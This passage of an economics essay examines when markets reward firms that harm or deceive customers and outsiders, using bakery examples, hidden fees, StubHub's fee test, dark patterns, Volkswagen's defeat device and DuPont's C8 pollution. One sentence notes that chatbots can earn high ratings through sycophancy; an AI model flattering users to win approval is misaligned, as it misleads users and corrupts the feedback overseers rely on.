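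Dutta and Radner show that such a bakery can still attract investors. If investors can get 8% elsewhere and a firm could return 12%, the firm can give up as much as a third of its potential return and still raise money. Only a firm that can barely offer the market rate has to maximise profit. As long as new firms vary enough in how they behave, practically all the old firms in the market will eventually be ones that did not maximise profit, even if new maximisers keep arriving.

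The result depends on some firms being more productive than others. If rivals could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, competition for investors' money could force every firm to maximise profit. Dutta and Radner also leave open whether takeovers would change the outcome, since a company with a lot of cash attracts buyers who would pay it out. And as the bakery example shows, a firm that is certain to fail may take several generations to do so. Still, the mechanism is realistic enough to show that Rauterberg was too pessimistic in saying that the market punishes any ethical conduct that cuts into profit. A firm with an advantage over its rivals can spend some of the resulting money on things that don't maximise profit. It could spend that money on its customers, but the surviving firms in the model use it to build larger cash reserves. A firm that hoards cash may be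 as willing to put chalk in its bread as one that pays dividends.

Market power is another reason why profit-maximisers may not survive best. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, considers a firm that sacrifices some of its own profit to hurt its rivals more. If an airline starts a price war that costs it £1 million and its competitor £3 million, it reduces its own chances of survival but improves its position relative to the competitor. Passengers get cheap tickets during the price war, but may face higher fares later if only one airline is left.

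### Efficiency and profit are different things

Alchian expected profits to go to firms that were relatively efficient. If that is right, selection should help customers, since a bakery that needs less labour and flour for each loaf can charge less. But a bakery can also make a profit because people are willing to pay high prices, and most data on firms record only revenue, which doesn't separate efficiency from high prices. Suppose one bakery makes 100 loaves per worker each day and sells them at £2 each, while another makes 80 and sells them at £3. Measured by sales, the second bakery looks more productive, at £240 per worker against £200, although it makes fewer loaves per worker.

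Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Producers that made more from the same inputs tended to charge lower prices, while those that looked productive when output was measured in money tended to charge higher ones. Technical efficiency and demand both affected survival, but they had opposite effects on prices. Earlier studies had not separated the two and so had understated how much each affected survival.

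This is better news for customers than the older studies were, because efficiency helps a producer survive more than those studies suggested, and efficient producers also tend to charge less. However, producers survive because they are profitable, and efficiency is only one source of profit. Another is strong demand. A bakery's loaves may be in demand because the bread is excellent, because the bakery is next to the station, or because its customers don't know about a cheaper one nearby.

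### When profit tracks customer benefit

As the chalky loaf showed, profit is a good proxy for serving customers only if buyers are informed. The chalk saved the baker 30p a loaf, but if buyers knew about it, she would have to cut her price by £1.50 to leave them as well off, so she would lose £1.20 on each loaf. Informed buyers also give her a reason to improve her bread. If better flour costs 20p more and makes the loaf worth 50p more to them, she can raise her price by 40p, and both she and her customers gain.

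Buyers need competition among sellers as well as good information. A baker with no rivals could charge £2.99 for an accurately described loaf that is worth £3 to the buyer. She would have good reason to make good bread, because she would collect nearly all of its value, but each buyer would be only a penny better off than without the loaf. Rivals would force her to leave more of that value to her customers.

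Rival firms are of little use to customers who cannot easily switch to them. Changing bakeries takes a minute, but moving a company's accounts to different software can take months. If switching would cost a customer £500, the current supplier can raise its price by up to £500, or make its service worse by the same value, before the customer has a reason to leave. In such a market, suppliers may compete hard for new customers and then neglect them.

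Finally, for profit to track the good of everyone, and not only of customers, the sale must impose no external costs. A bakery that saves money by filling the street with smoke may pass the saving on to its customers, but the smoke still harms its neighbours.

These conditions hold better in some markets than in others. They hold fairly well for bread, which people buy every week and can taste, but much less well for pensions, which people choose a few times in their lives and may not be able to judge until they retire.

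### A formula for selection

It is possible to work out exactly how much the growth of some firms and the decline of others changes the average customer benefit in a market. Let *b* be the benefit that a firm gives each customer, and let *w* be its growth factor, so that *w* = 1.1 means the firm has 10% more customers after one period. If no firm changes its behaviour, then over one period:

**Change in average *b* = Cov(*w*, *b*) / mean of *w***

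Cov is the covariance of *w* and *b*, which is positive when firms with high *b* tend to grow faster and negative when they tend to grow more slowly. It equals the average of *w* × *b* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *b*, with all averages weighted by market share.

A firm's new market share is its old share times *w*, divided by the mean of *w*, because the whole market has grown by that factor. The new average benefit is therefore the old average of *w* × *b* divided by the mean of *w*. Subtracting the old average of *b* gives the change in average benefit, which is the covariance of *w* and *b* divided by the mean of *w*.

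The formula is part of an equation that George Price devised in 1970 to describe evolution. *The reason why profitable firms do not necessarily grow* (Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe, 2014) applies it to firms, and it works equally well for any population whose members grow at different rates, such as competing versions of a chatbot. The formula does not require that customers get what is good for them. Average benefit rises if the more beneficial firms grow faster, and falls if the less beneficial ones do.

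Imagine four banks of equal size, with *b* measured in pounds per customer per month:

- The generous bank gives a benefit of 10. It has little profit left to spend on new branches, so its growth factor is 1.1.
- The good bank gives a benefit of 8 and keeps a little more for itself. Its growth factor is 1.2.
- The hidden-fee bank advertises an attractive account but recovers the money through charges that customers do not notice. The benefit is only 2, but the fees pay for rapid expansion, and its growth factor is 1.3.
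- The bad bank gives a benefit of 1. Customers can see how bad it is, and its growth factor is 0.9.

The average benefit starts at 5.25 and the average growth factor is 1.125. The average of *w* × *b* is (11 + 9.6 + 2.6 + 0.9) / 4, or 6.025. The covariance is 6.025 minus 1.125 × 5.25, or about 0.119. Dividing this by 1.125 shows that the average benefit rises by about 0.11 in the first period. If the growth factors stay the same, the market develops as follows.

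| Periods elapsed | Generous bank's share | Good bank's share | Hidden-fee bank's share | Bad bank's share | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5.25 |
| 2 | 23% | 28% | 33% | 16% | 5.40 |
| 10 | 11% | 27% | 60% | 2% | 4.51 |
| 30 | 1% | 8% | 91% | 0% | 2.54 |

Average benefit rises in the first two periods, but only because the worst bank is losing customers. An observer who studied only those periods would conclude that competition was working. Among the other three banks, the less a bank gives its customers, the faster it grows, so the covariance turns negative once the worst bank is small enough. From the third period onwards, the average falls towards 2, the benefit that the hidden-fee bank provides.

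The customers in this example choose an attractive advertisement, and the hidden fees come with it. Holm and colleagues describe the same problem in animal breeding, where breeders who select for one characteristic often get another that they did not want. They also explain that profitable firms may fail to grow because their owners prefer not to reinvest, or because expanding firms have to offer higher wages to attract staff. The growth factors of real banks would therefore follow profit less closely than they do in this example.

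Price's full equation has a second term for changes inside the firms, which can easily be the larger one. If the good bank copied the hidden fees during the first period and its benefit dropped from 8 to 2, the average would fall to about 3.76 at once. Growth and decline alone would take more than ten periods to lower it that far. Likewise, a good practice that rivals copy can help customers long before the firm that invented it has taken over the market.

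The example leaves out learning by buyers and entry by rivals, both of which often protect customers. Some customers of the hidden-fee bank will eventually read their statements, complain to their friends and leave. If its growth factor then fell permanently below 1.2, the good bank would be the fastest-growing of the four and the average would tend to 8. The average would not reach 10 because the generous bank would still be reinvesting too little to keep up. A new bank with a benefit of 9 and a growth factor of 1.35 would serve customers better still, but a new bank could also do better for its owners by hiding its fees even more effectively. How long the hidden fees last therefore depends on whether anyone gains by exposing them.

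### Does fiercer competition make firms less ethical?

So far this section has treated firms' habits as fixed, but competition might also change what a firm is willing to do. People who defend selling weapons to dictators or overprescribing opioids often say that "if I don't do it, someone else will". In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) examined whether this excuse becomes more persuasive as competition increases, and concluded that it does not when firms are free to set their prices.

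In their model, firms care about profit but also, to some degree, about the effects of what they sell. Each firm chooses a price and how ethically to behave. Customers may like ethical behaviour, as buyers of fair-trade coffee do, or dislike it, as patients who want an unnecessary prescription may. Fiercer competition makes customers quicker to leave, which increases the temptation to please them by unethical means. But it also lowers prices, so each customer is worth less to the firm, which weakens the temptation. In the model these two effects cancel out exactly.

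Suppose a firm cares only about the effects of its own sales. Let *p* be the price and *a* the level of ethical behaviour. Let *c*(*a*) be the cost of making one unit, and φ(*a*) the amount, in money, by which customers dislike the ethical choice (negative if they like it). Customers respond to the net price, *p* + φ(*a*). Let *W*(*a*) be the good each unit does for society and α the weight the firm gives it. The firm's gain from each sale, including its moral satisfaction, is *p* − *c*(*a*) + α*W*(*a*). For any given net price, it sells the same quantity whatever *a* is, so it should choose the *a* that maximises α*W*(*a*) − *c*(*a*) − φ(*a*). Demand does not appear in that expression, so the best choice of *a* does not depend on the strength of competition.

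For example, suppose customers will pay 20p more for a loaf with a sweetener that is bad for them, and the sweetener costs the baker nothing. If he minds the harm as much as losing 30p, he leaves the sweetener out and forgoes the extra 20p. If he minds the harm only as much as losing 10p, he adds the sweetener. His choice is the same whether he has one rival or ten.

The cancellation does not occur when prices cannot change. A clinic that receives a fixed fee per patient loses the whole fee whenever a patient goes to a more obliging doctor, and more competition does not reduce the fee. Competition between such clinics makes their doctors less ethical if patients want opioids and more ethical if patients want careful treatment.

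When margins are very thin, the most ethical firms cannot keep to their standards without losing money. Suppose a plain loaf costs £1 to make and competition has pushed the price of a sweetened loaf down to £1.10. A baker who refuses to use the sweetener can charge only 90p, and loses 10p on every loaf. He must either start using it or find somebody to cover his losses. Dewatripont and Tirole find that under intense competition all firms in such a market end up behaving like the least ethical of the profit-making ones. They argue that non-profit organisations may therefore need protection from profit-making rivals in fields such as health and education.

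The main result is a good reply to the claim that competition itself corrupts firms. But it applies only to firms whose owners or managers have some ethical concern and weigh harm in proportion to its amount. It doesn't cover a baker who follows an absolute rule against adulterating bread. The model also describes what a given set of firms will choose, not which of them will grow. A decent firm may behave just as well under fierce competition as under mild, and still grow more slowly each year than a rival with more profit to reinvest, as the generous bank does.

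## When does it pay a firm to deceive its customers?

Customers need not rely on a seller's ethics if they can see what they are getting. American company lawyers often give this as a reason for letting directors answer to shareholders alone. The law professor Yosifon sets out the usual reasoning in *Towards a Firm-Based Theory of Consumption*. A firm must satisfy its customers to stay in business, and they can inspect its goods before paying and stop buying if they are disappointed. Defenders of this view expect government regulators to handle what customers can't easily judge, such as the nicotine in a cigarette or a mortgage rate that rises later. Yosifon doubts that either safeguard is adequate.

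Whether deception pays depends heavily on when a buyer can judge quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a chair, before they pay for it, and an experience good, such as a haircut, only afterwards. They cannot judge a credence good even after using it. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced this last category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), with repairs as their main example. If a garage replaces a part that didn't need replacing, the driver gets back a car that runs well and cannot tell that it would have run just as well with the old part. Many products have qualities of all three kinds. A diner can read a restaurant's prices at the door and taste the soup at the table, but may never find out whether the kitchen was clean.

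A market can fail when buyers can't judge quality, even if no seller lies. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof discussed used cars, whose owners know much more about them than buyers do. Suppose half the cars are good and half are bad ones, or lemons. A good car is worth £5,000 to its owner and £6,000 to a buyer, while a lemon is worth £2,000 to its owner and £3,000 to a buyer. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay at most £4,500, the average value of a car to them. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons are left, and buyers who realise this will pay no more than £3,000. No good cars are sold, although each sale would have made the buyer and seller £1,000 better off between them. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives away, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

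### When future sales keep a seller honest

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that the prospect of repeat sales can keep a seller honest without any help from the courts, as long as the price is higher than the cost of making a good product. A baker who profits from selling good bread has a reason not to cheat her regular customers, because she would lose that profit if they left. She would not have this reason if she only broke even on good bread, and neither does someone selling a used car, who sells it only once.

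Let *m* be a firm's honest profit per period and *g* the extra profit from cheating. Let *q* be the chance, in each period, that customers discover the cheating, and suppose that they then leave for good. Finally, let *d* be the discount factor, which is what £1 in the next period is worth today. Then:

**Value of honesty = *m* / (1 − *d*)**

**Value of cheating = (*m* + *g*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*))**

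A firm that deceives its customers earns more in each period, but it has to discount future profits more heavily because it earns them only if nobody has found out.

Suppose an honest bakery makes £10,000 a year, using chalk would add £5,000, and *d* is 0.9. Staying honest is worth £10,000 / (1 − 0.9), or £100,000. The value of cheating depends on the chance of discovery.

| Chance of discovery each year | Average time before discovery | Value of cheating |
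|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | £27,000 |
| 10% | 10 years | £79,000 |
| 5.6% | 18 years | £100,000 |
| 2% | 50 years | £127,000 |

By cheating for one more year, the baker gains £5,000 but risks a business that will be worth £100,000 next year, or £90,000 in today's money. The gain equals the expected loss when *q* is 5 / 90, or about 5.6%. For a baker who wants to stay in business, adding chalk is therefore a bad investment if customers can taste it, but may be a good one if only a laboratory can detect it.

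A firm is more tempted to cheat when its honest profit is smaller. If competition cut that profit to £2,000 a year, the honest business would be worth only £20,000, and cheating would pay at any chance of discovery below about 28%. Competition lowers prices, but where buyers can't judge quality it can also leave sellers with too little to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler argued that firms compete for the margin by spending money they can't recover, for example on advertising or an expensive shopfront. A baker who spends £100,000 on a shopfront with no resale value and then earns £10,000 a year makes no profit overall, but she still loses a £100,000 business if her customers leave.

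Impatience has a similar effect. With *d* at 0.5, the original bakery would gain from cheating at any *q* below 50%. A manager who expects to leave soon and whose bonus is based on this year's profit may discount the firm's future at least that heavily, even if its shareholders do not.

### Why rivals may leave fees hidden

In the earlier example of the four banks, hidden fees lasted until someone gained by exposing them. In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, Gabaix and Laibson show why a rival might not advertise another bank's hidden charges to win its customers, even if advertising were free.

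Gabaix and Laibson imagine a Hilton hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and telephone calls when they book, but end up paying $20 for them. For simplicity, the extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. A rival called Transparent charges $100 with free extras and warns the public about Hilton. A guest who understands the warning books the $80 room at Hilton and avoids the extras, perhaps by taking a taxi instead of hiring a car and paying to park it. If she would pay $10 to avoid that inconvenience, her stay costs the equivalent of $90, still less than Transparent's $100. Transparent's campaign has helped her and hurt Hilton, but brought Transparent no business. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

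The hotels do not get rich in this example, because competition forces them to return the money from the extras through cheaper rooms. If a quarter of guests know how to avoid the extras, Hilton must charge $85 for the room to cover its costs. The other three-quarters pay $105 in all, while those who avoid the extras pay $85 and bear inconvenience equivalent to $10. The guests who pay for the extras therefore subsidise those who avoid them, who have no reason to want the system to change.

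If every customer were wary, hiding a price would backfire, because people would assume that any hidden price is high. Gabaix and Laibson cite surveys suggesting that many customers are not wary. Only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, and about half the people in a British survey said they had no idea what their own bank charged for common services. But the argument works best for extras that customers can avoid. If the $20 were compulsory, even a well-informed guest would have to pay it, so an honest hotel with slightly lower costs could win her over.

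### StubHub's test of late fees

StubHub, an American ticket resale website, charged buyers a compulsory fee of about 15% on top of the ticket price. From January 2014 it included this fee in the first price that customers saw, while Ticketmaster and others added theirs at the checkout. For about ten days in August 2015, StubHub randomly assigned half its American visitors to a version that revealed the fee only at the checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results for several million users.

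Visitors who saw the fee late spent almost 21% more. They were about 14% more likely to buy at least once, and those who bought spent about 5% more on average. The late fee surprised people. These visitors were 19% more likely to select a ticket, but only about 19% of those who reached the last page and saw the full price bought, compared with 33% of those who had known the price all along. The extra people who selected a ticket more than made up for those who gave up. Many did not go back, though it was free and took one click. Experience protected people only partly, since late fees still raised spending by 15% among those who had visited the site ten or more times.

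Blake and colleagues found that StubHub buyers who were shown the fee late were about 3% less likely than other buyers to abandon the site over the next 12 months. This suggests that they did not feel cheated, but the evidence is weaker than it appears, because the study could not follow people who left without buying, and a buyer who disliked the fee might still have been pleased with the service. Buyers also got better seats for some of the extra money they spent, so it was not all a loss to them. But nothing in the data suggests that hiding the fee reduced StubHub's future sales, and after the test the company switched the whole site to showing fees late.

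The result may not apply everywhere. Blake and colleagues mention a large German cinema that hid a surcharge for 3D films until the checkout. More customers began to buy, but more dropped out at the end, and the two effects cancelled out. Even so, StubHub displayed the full price upfront for over a year and a half and stopped when showing it only at checkout earned more.

American regulators later changed firms' incentives. Since 12 May 2025, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has required sellers of live-event tickets to show the total price up front. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *StubHub to pay $10 million for failing to disclose full price* (2026), the FTC alleged that StubHub still omitted the total from its first three price displays, including those for National Football League tickets around the announcement of the season's schedule on 14 May. StubHub agreed to pay $10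 million but disputed the FTC's view. It said in FOX 29's *StubHub reaches settlement to refund $10 million to customers over 'deceptive' pricing* that the case concerned a limited number of transactions over three days.

### Manipulation that customers barely notice

A late fee is one example of a dark pattern, an interface design that steers people towards choices they would not otherwise make. Strahilevitz (2022), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, describes two experiments that he and Jamie Luguri ran on samples resembling American adult internet users. In the first, people answered questions about privacy and then learned that the researchers had signed them up for a data protection plan, which would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. They could accept or decline it.

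A control group chose between two plain options, and 11% accepted. A second group faced mild manipulation: the "accept" box was already ticked and labelled "recommended", and anyone who chose "other options" had to state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. In this group, 26% accepted. People in a third group who tried to decline also had to get through several more screens with ten-second countdowns, and 42% of the group accepted.

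About 13% of the people who saw the aggressive version expressed anger, compared with 6% in each of the other groups, and 11% quit the survey, compared with 1.5% of those who saw the mild version. The mild version more than doubled acceptance with no meaningful backlash. In terms of the honesty condition, it offered a large *g* at almost no risk, while the aggressive version gave customers an obvious reason to leave. A firm that wanted to profit from manipulation would therefore do well to keep it mild.

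The second experiment, with 3,777 people, varied the monthly charge as well as the design. Raising the charge from $8.99 to $38.99 only reduced acceptance from 19.8% to 17.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers put the price in small grey print, people ended up in a better mood than the control group. Half the participants also had to answer a confusing question about whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them accepted the plan by answering yes, but half of those who accepted did not realise they had.

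Nobody in these experiments actually paid the charge, and about three-quarters of participants in the second experiment said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month. Strahilevitz thinks the share who would really have cancelled is probably much lower. A single survey also can't show how customers would feel after a year of unwanted bills. Still, the experiments explain why a firm that learns from clicks and satisfaction scores might never notice that it was misleading people. Chatbots can earn high ratings through sycophancy in much the same way.

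The theory that repeat sales keep firms honest fits subscriptions poorly, because customers keep being charged until they manage to cancel. In 2023 the FTC sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people in Prime without their clear consent and had deliberately made cancelling difficult. Staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War, and the agency counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in it. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

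### Products that behave well only when tested

From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars drove well, and buyers who had paid for "clean diesel" could not detect the extra pollution by driving them, so cleanliness was a credence quality.

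Repeating the official test would not have exposed the software. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by using portable equipment to measure the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. After the American authorities made the matter public in September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of much larger sums to buy back or repair cars and compensate their owners.

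Yet in 2016, the year after the scandal broke, Volkswagen sold more vehicles than any other carmaker. The honesty condition assumes that a firm loses all its customers when they discover its cheating, but firms often keep many of them. If the bakery lost only a fifth of its value because most customers forgave it, and it then stopped cheating, cheating would pay at any chance of discovery below 28% instead of 5.6%. Legal penalties can make up for the smaller loss of customers, but they must be very large when discovery is unlikely. At a 2% chance of discovery, getting caught would have to cost the bakery £250,000 in today's money to cancel out a gain of £5,000.

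It is hard to estimate how much corporate cheating goes undiscovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) does so using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the energy company Enron. After Enron's fraud came to light in late 2001, Andersen's other clients needed new auditors, and journalists and investors began to examine them closely. This uncovered frauds that had begun before anyone expected such scrutiny. If, for example, 3% of Andersen's former clients were found to have committed fraud, compared with 1% of similar companies, one could infer that ordinary scrutiny catches about a third of frauds.

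The inference assumes that Andersen's clients were originally no more dishonest than other companies, and Dyck and colleagues found no sign on any of eight measures that they were more dishonest. They estimate that a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year (between 7% and 14%, allowing for error). The extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, so the true figures could be worse. But these are allegations that companies settled out of court, so nobody proved that the alleged misconduct was intentional.

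Securities fraud means misleading investors, and a company can do that while treating its customers well. The two sometimes overlap. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for failing to disclose that much of its revenue came from fixing prices with its rival Christie's, at the expense of both houses' customers. One-third is also not the *q* in the honesty condition, because it is the chance of discovery over a whole fraud, while *q* is the chance in a single year. If frauds typically lasted five years, one-third would correspond to about 8% a year.

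*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), an earlier study of large American companies, found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played important parts in exposing fraud, and that exposure did not depend on the obvious watchdogs, such as auditors and investors. People were more likely to speak up when they had inside information or could expect a financial reward. The hope of a better reputation did little to motivate them, except journalists in big cases.

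### What makes honesty pay

The same estimates imply that roughly nine in ten large companies do not commit securities fraud in a given year. Many firms have valuable reputations to protect, and their customers talk to each other. Online reviews let one customer warn thousands of others about a bad dinner. Michael Luca, in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), estimated that an extra star on Yelp raised a Seattle restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. The effect came from independent restaurants, not chains, which already had reputations. Reviews give a seller good reason to improve whatever customers notice. They are less useful when a firm hides information in small grey print and customers leave happier as a result.

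A warranty can restore the market for good used cars. If an owner promises a full refund to any buyer who finds a serious fault within a year, the promise costs her very little when the car is good. The owner of a lemon can't afford to make the same promise, because the buyer would soon return the car. Buyers can therefore trust the promise without trusting the seller, as long as she will still be there to pay and any serious fault appears within the year. A refund doesn't help a driver who never learns that his garage replaced a part that still worked.

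When customers can't judge a quality themselves, someone else has to judge it and publish the result. Diners, for example, can hardly judge a restaurant's hygiene. In 1998 Los Angeles County began to require restaurants to display a card in the window with a grade based on their latest hygiene inspection, so that diners could check the grade before sitting down. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

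Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader cast doubt on the last of these findings when they re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the cards appeared, so illness was bound to fall afterwards, and it fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. The cards may well have made restaurants care more about their grades, since a grade in the window affects sales, but it is much less clear whether they made the food safer.

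## Why do firms harm people who are not their customers?

Reviews, warranties and hygiene grades protect customers, but they do little for a bakery's neighbor who never shops there, because she can't punish it by taking her business elsewhere. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a sale. Volkswagen's diesels drove well, but most of the harm from their exhaust fell on people who didn't own them. Customer satisfaction doesn't measure such harm, much as a user's rating of a chatbot doesn't measure its effects on everyone else.

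A firm doesn't have to deceive anyone to profit from something that harms people who aren't its customers. Unlike putting chalk in the bread, which depends on customers not knowing, running a smoky oven can be profitable even if every customer knows about it, as long as they like the bread and the smoke doesn't reach their homes.

### A tax on smoke

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou made this problem a standard part of economics. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he argued that industrialists generally care about the private product of their operations, not the social product, which includes gains and losses to everybody. Self-interest therefore directs resources well only where the two products are the same. He observed that factory smoke in large towns "inflicts a heavy uncharged loss on the community" (quoted in Knowledge Problem, *Anatomy of Market Failure I*).

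Suppose a bakery sells its bread for £200 a batch. Each extra batch in a day costs more to make than the last, because the staff have to work overtime. Each batch also does £50 of smoke damage to the neighbours. Smokeless bakeries elsewhere sell the same bread at the same price, so customers lose nothing if this one bakes less.

| Batch | Cost to the baker | Baker's profit | Smoke damage | Gain to everyone |
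|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | £100 | £100 | £50 | £50 |
| 2nd | £120 | £80 | £50 | £30 |
| 3rd | £140 | £60 | £50 | £10 |
| 4th | £160 | £40 | £50 | −£10 |
| 5th | £180 | £20 | £50 | −£30 |
| 6th | £220 | −£20 | £50 | −£70 |

The baker stops after five batches, which earn her a profit of £300 and do £250 of damage, for an overall gain of £50. Three batches would give the largest overall gain, £90, from a profit of £240 and damage of £150. The fourth and fifth batches earn her another £60 and cost her neighbours another £100.

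If the government charges her £50 for the smoke from each batch, her profit on each batch equals the figure in the last column, so she stops at three. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, although some historians deny that Pigou advocated such taxes. The three batches still do £150 of damage, which the neighbours bear unless the government passes the revenue on to them.

A tax on the smoke works better than a tax on the bread, which would give the baker no reason to buy a filter. If a filter that removes all the smoke costs £15 a batch, a baker who faces a smoke tax of £50 a batch will fit it and go back to baking five batches. The overall gain is then £225, much more than she could achieve by baking less. Officials also need a good estimate of the damage. If they thought the smoke did only £10 of harm per batch and taxed it at that rate, she would pay the tax instead of fitting the filter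 and bake five batches as before.

### Bargaining instead of a tax

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected to the usual approach to such cases, which is to ask how to restrain whoever causes the harm. In his example, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor at work. Stopping the machines would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. The people involved can often work out for themselves which harm that is.

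Suppose the law lets the baker make smoke. A filter for five batches costs £75 a day and saves the neighbours £250, so if they offer her £100 a day to fit one, she gains £25 and they gain £150. If the law instead gives the neighbours a right to clean air, the baker buys the filter herself, because they would want at least £250 a day to put up with the smoke. She fits the filter in both cases, and the law affects only who pays for it.

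Such a bargain requires everyone to know who has the right, where the smoke comes from and what it does, and to be able to reach and enforce an agreement for less than it is worth to them. A doctor and a confectioner may manage this, but 5,000 neighbours probably won't, since each would like the others to pay. Coase knew that bargaining is costly, and he thought this explained much of why laws and institutions matter. His argument is a good reason not to use a tax to settle every dispute between neighbours, but it offers little help to a town downwind of a chemical plant.

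### DuPont and C8

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) describes a case in which the neighbours could not bargain because they did not know about the pollution. From 1951 the chemical company DuPont used PFOA, also called C8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the Ohio River, the air and unmarked landfills. Shapira and Zingales reconstructed what the company knew from thousands of internal documents later disclosed in lawsuits.

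By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that C8 enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company knew that C8 doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in the body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported that exposed rats had given birth to pups with eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who worked with C8, and two of the babies had the same kind of defects. DuPont moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the surrounding community.

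In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from the area and found C8 in it. That May, senior executives met to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it with equipment to reduce the pollution, or keep using it without that equipment. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. But C8 supported a business that made $100–200 million a year, and the company carried on without the equipment and more than doubled production.

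According to a memo from the meeting, an incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. With future costs discounted, the total was $18.8 million in 1984 money. Shapira and Zingales put the harm at $369 million. That figure covers only six diseases, which an independent panel of scientists later linked to C8, among the 70,000 people who drank the most contaminated water. It includes medical bills and lost lives, which they valued at $3.6 million each, but not damage to the environment, harm to people elsewhere or the suffering of patients who survived. Even if the incinerator had prevented only a tenth of the harm they counted, it would have been worth nearly twice its cost.

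The calculation was different for DuPont's shareholders. The company eventually paid about $1.1 billion in settlements and penalties, nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. Because the payments were so far in the future, they were worth only about $100 million in 1984. Ignoring any loss of reputation, spending $18.8 million to avoid a $100 million bill makes financial sense only if the chance of having to pay it is at least 19%. Giving up C8 altogether would have cost about $1.1 billion in profits, so shareholders would have lost money by it even if punishment had been certain.

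Shapira and Zingales doubt that DuPont's executives put the chance of being punished as high as 19%, because the punishment depended on four pieces of luck. A farming family whose cattle had died happened to have a connection to Robert Bilott, a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files. DuPont's staff had written candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team then used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for blood tests and interviews, which produced the study that linked C8 to disease. If each event had an even chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

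That calculation gives the odds of the company being punished in one way, but it might have been caught in another. Bilott found out about C8 only after a 3M employee had reported concerns to the regulator and 3M had announced it would phase the chemical out. So the claim that the odds were below 19% is a plausible judgement rather than a measurement. Nobody knows what odds the executives had in mind, if they thought about odds at all.

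The documents contain no clear evidence that anyone consciously decided to harm the neighbours. The 1984 memo, which left out important findings, recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels was not a health hazard. But the executives knew that a toxic and unusually persistent chemical was in people's drinking water, and they showed little interest in learning more. When the company's scientists asked for money to study its effects in 1991, the eventual answer was to "do the study after we are sued". Competent people who had serious warnings made the choice that profit favoured, whether or not any of them calculated which choice was more profitable.

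DuPont took far more care with its workers than with its neighbours. One possible reason, suggested by financial research, is that companies generally lose much less reputation for harming outsiders than for wronging the people they do business with. The managers also had little to fear personally. By the time the press took a serious interest in 2003, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because it was respected and seemed unlikely to behave this way. The case therefore shows that a good reputation is not a reliable safeguard, though a single company cannot show how common such decisions are.

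### How large are the harms?

Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011), in *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, estimated the damage from each American industry's air pollution in 2002, not counting climate change. They modeled how pollution spreads to estimate the harm from one extra ton at each of 10,000 sources, then multiplied that by the tons each source emitted. The total was $184 billion. In seven industries, including waste incineration, sewage treatment, marinas and coal-fired power, the damage clearly exceeded value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus what it buys from other industries. Coal plants did $53 billion of damage, 2.2 times their value added.

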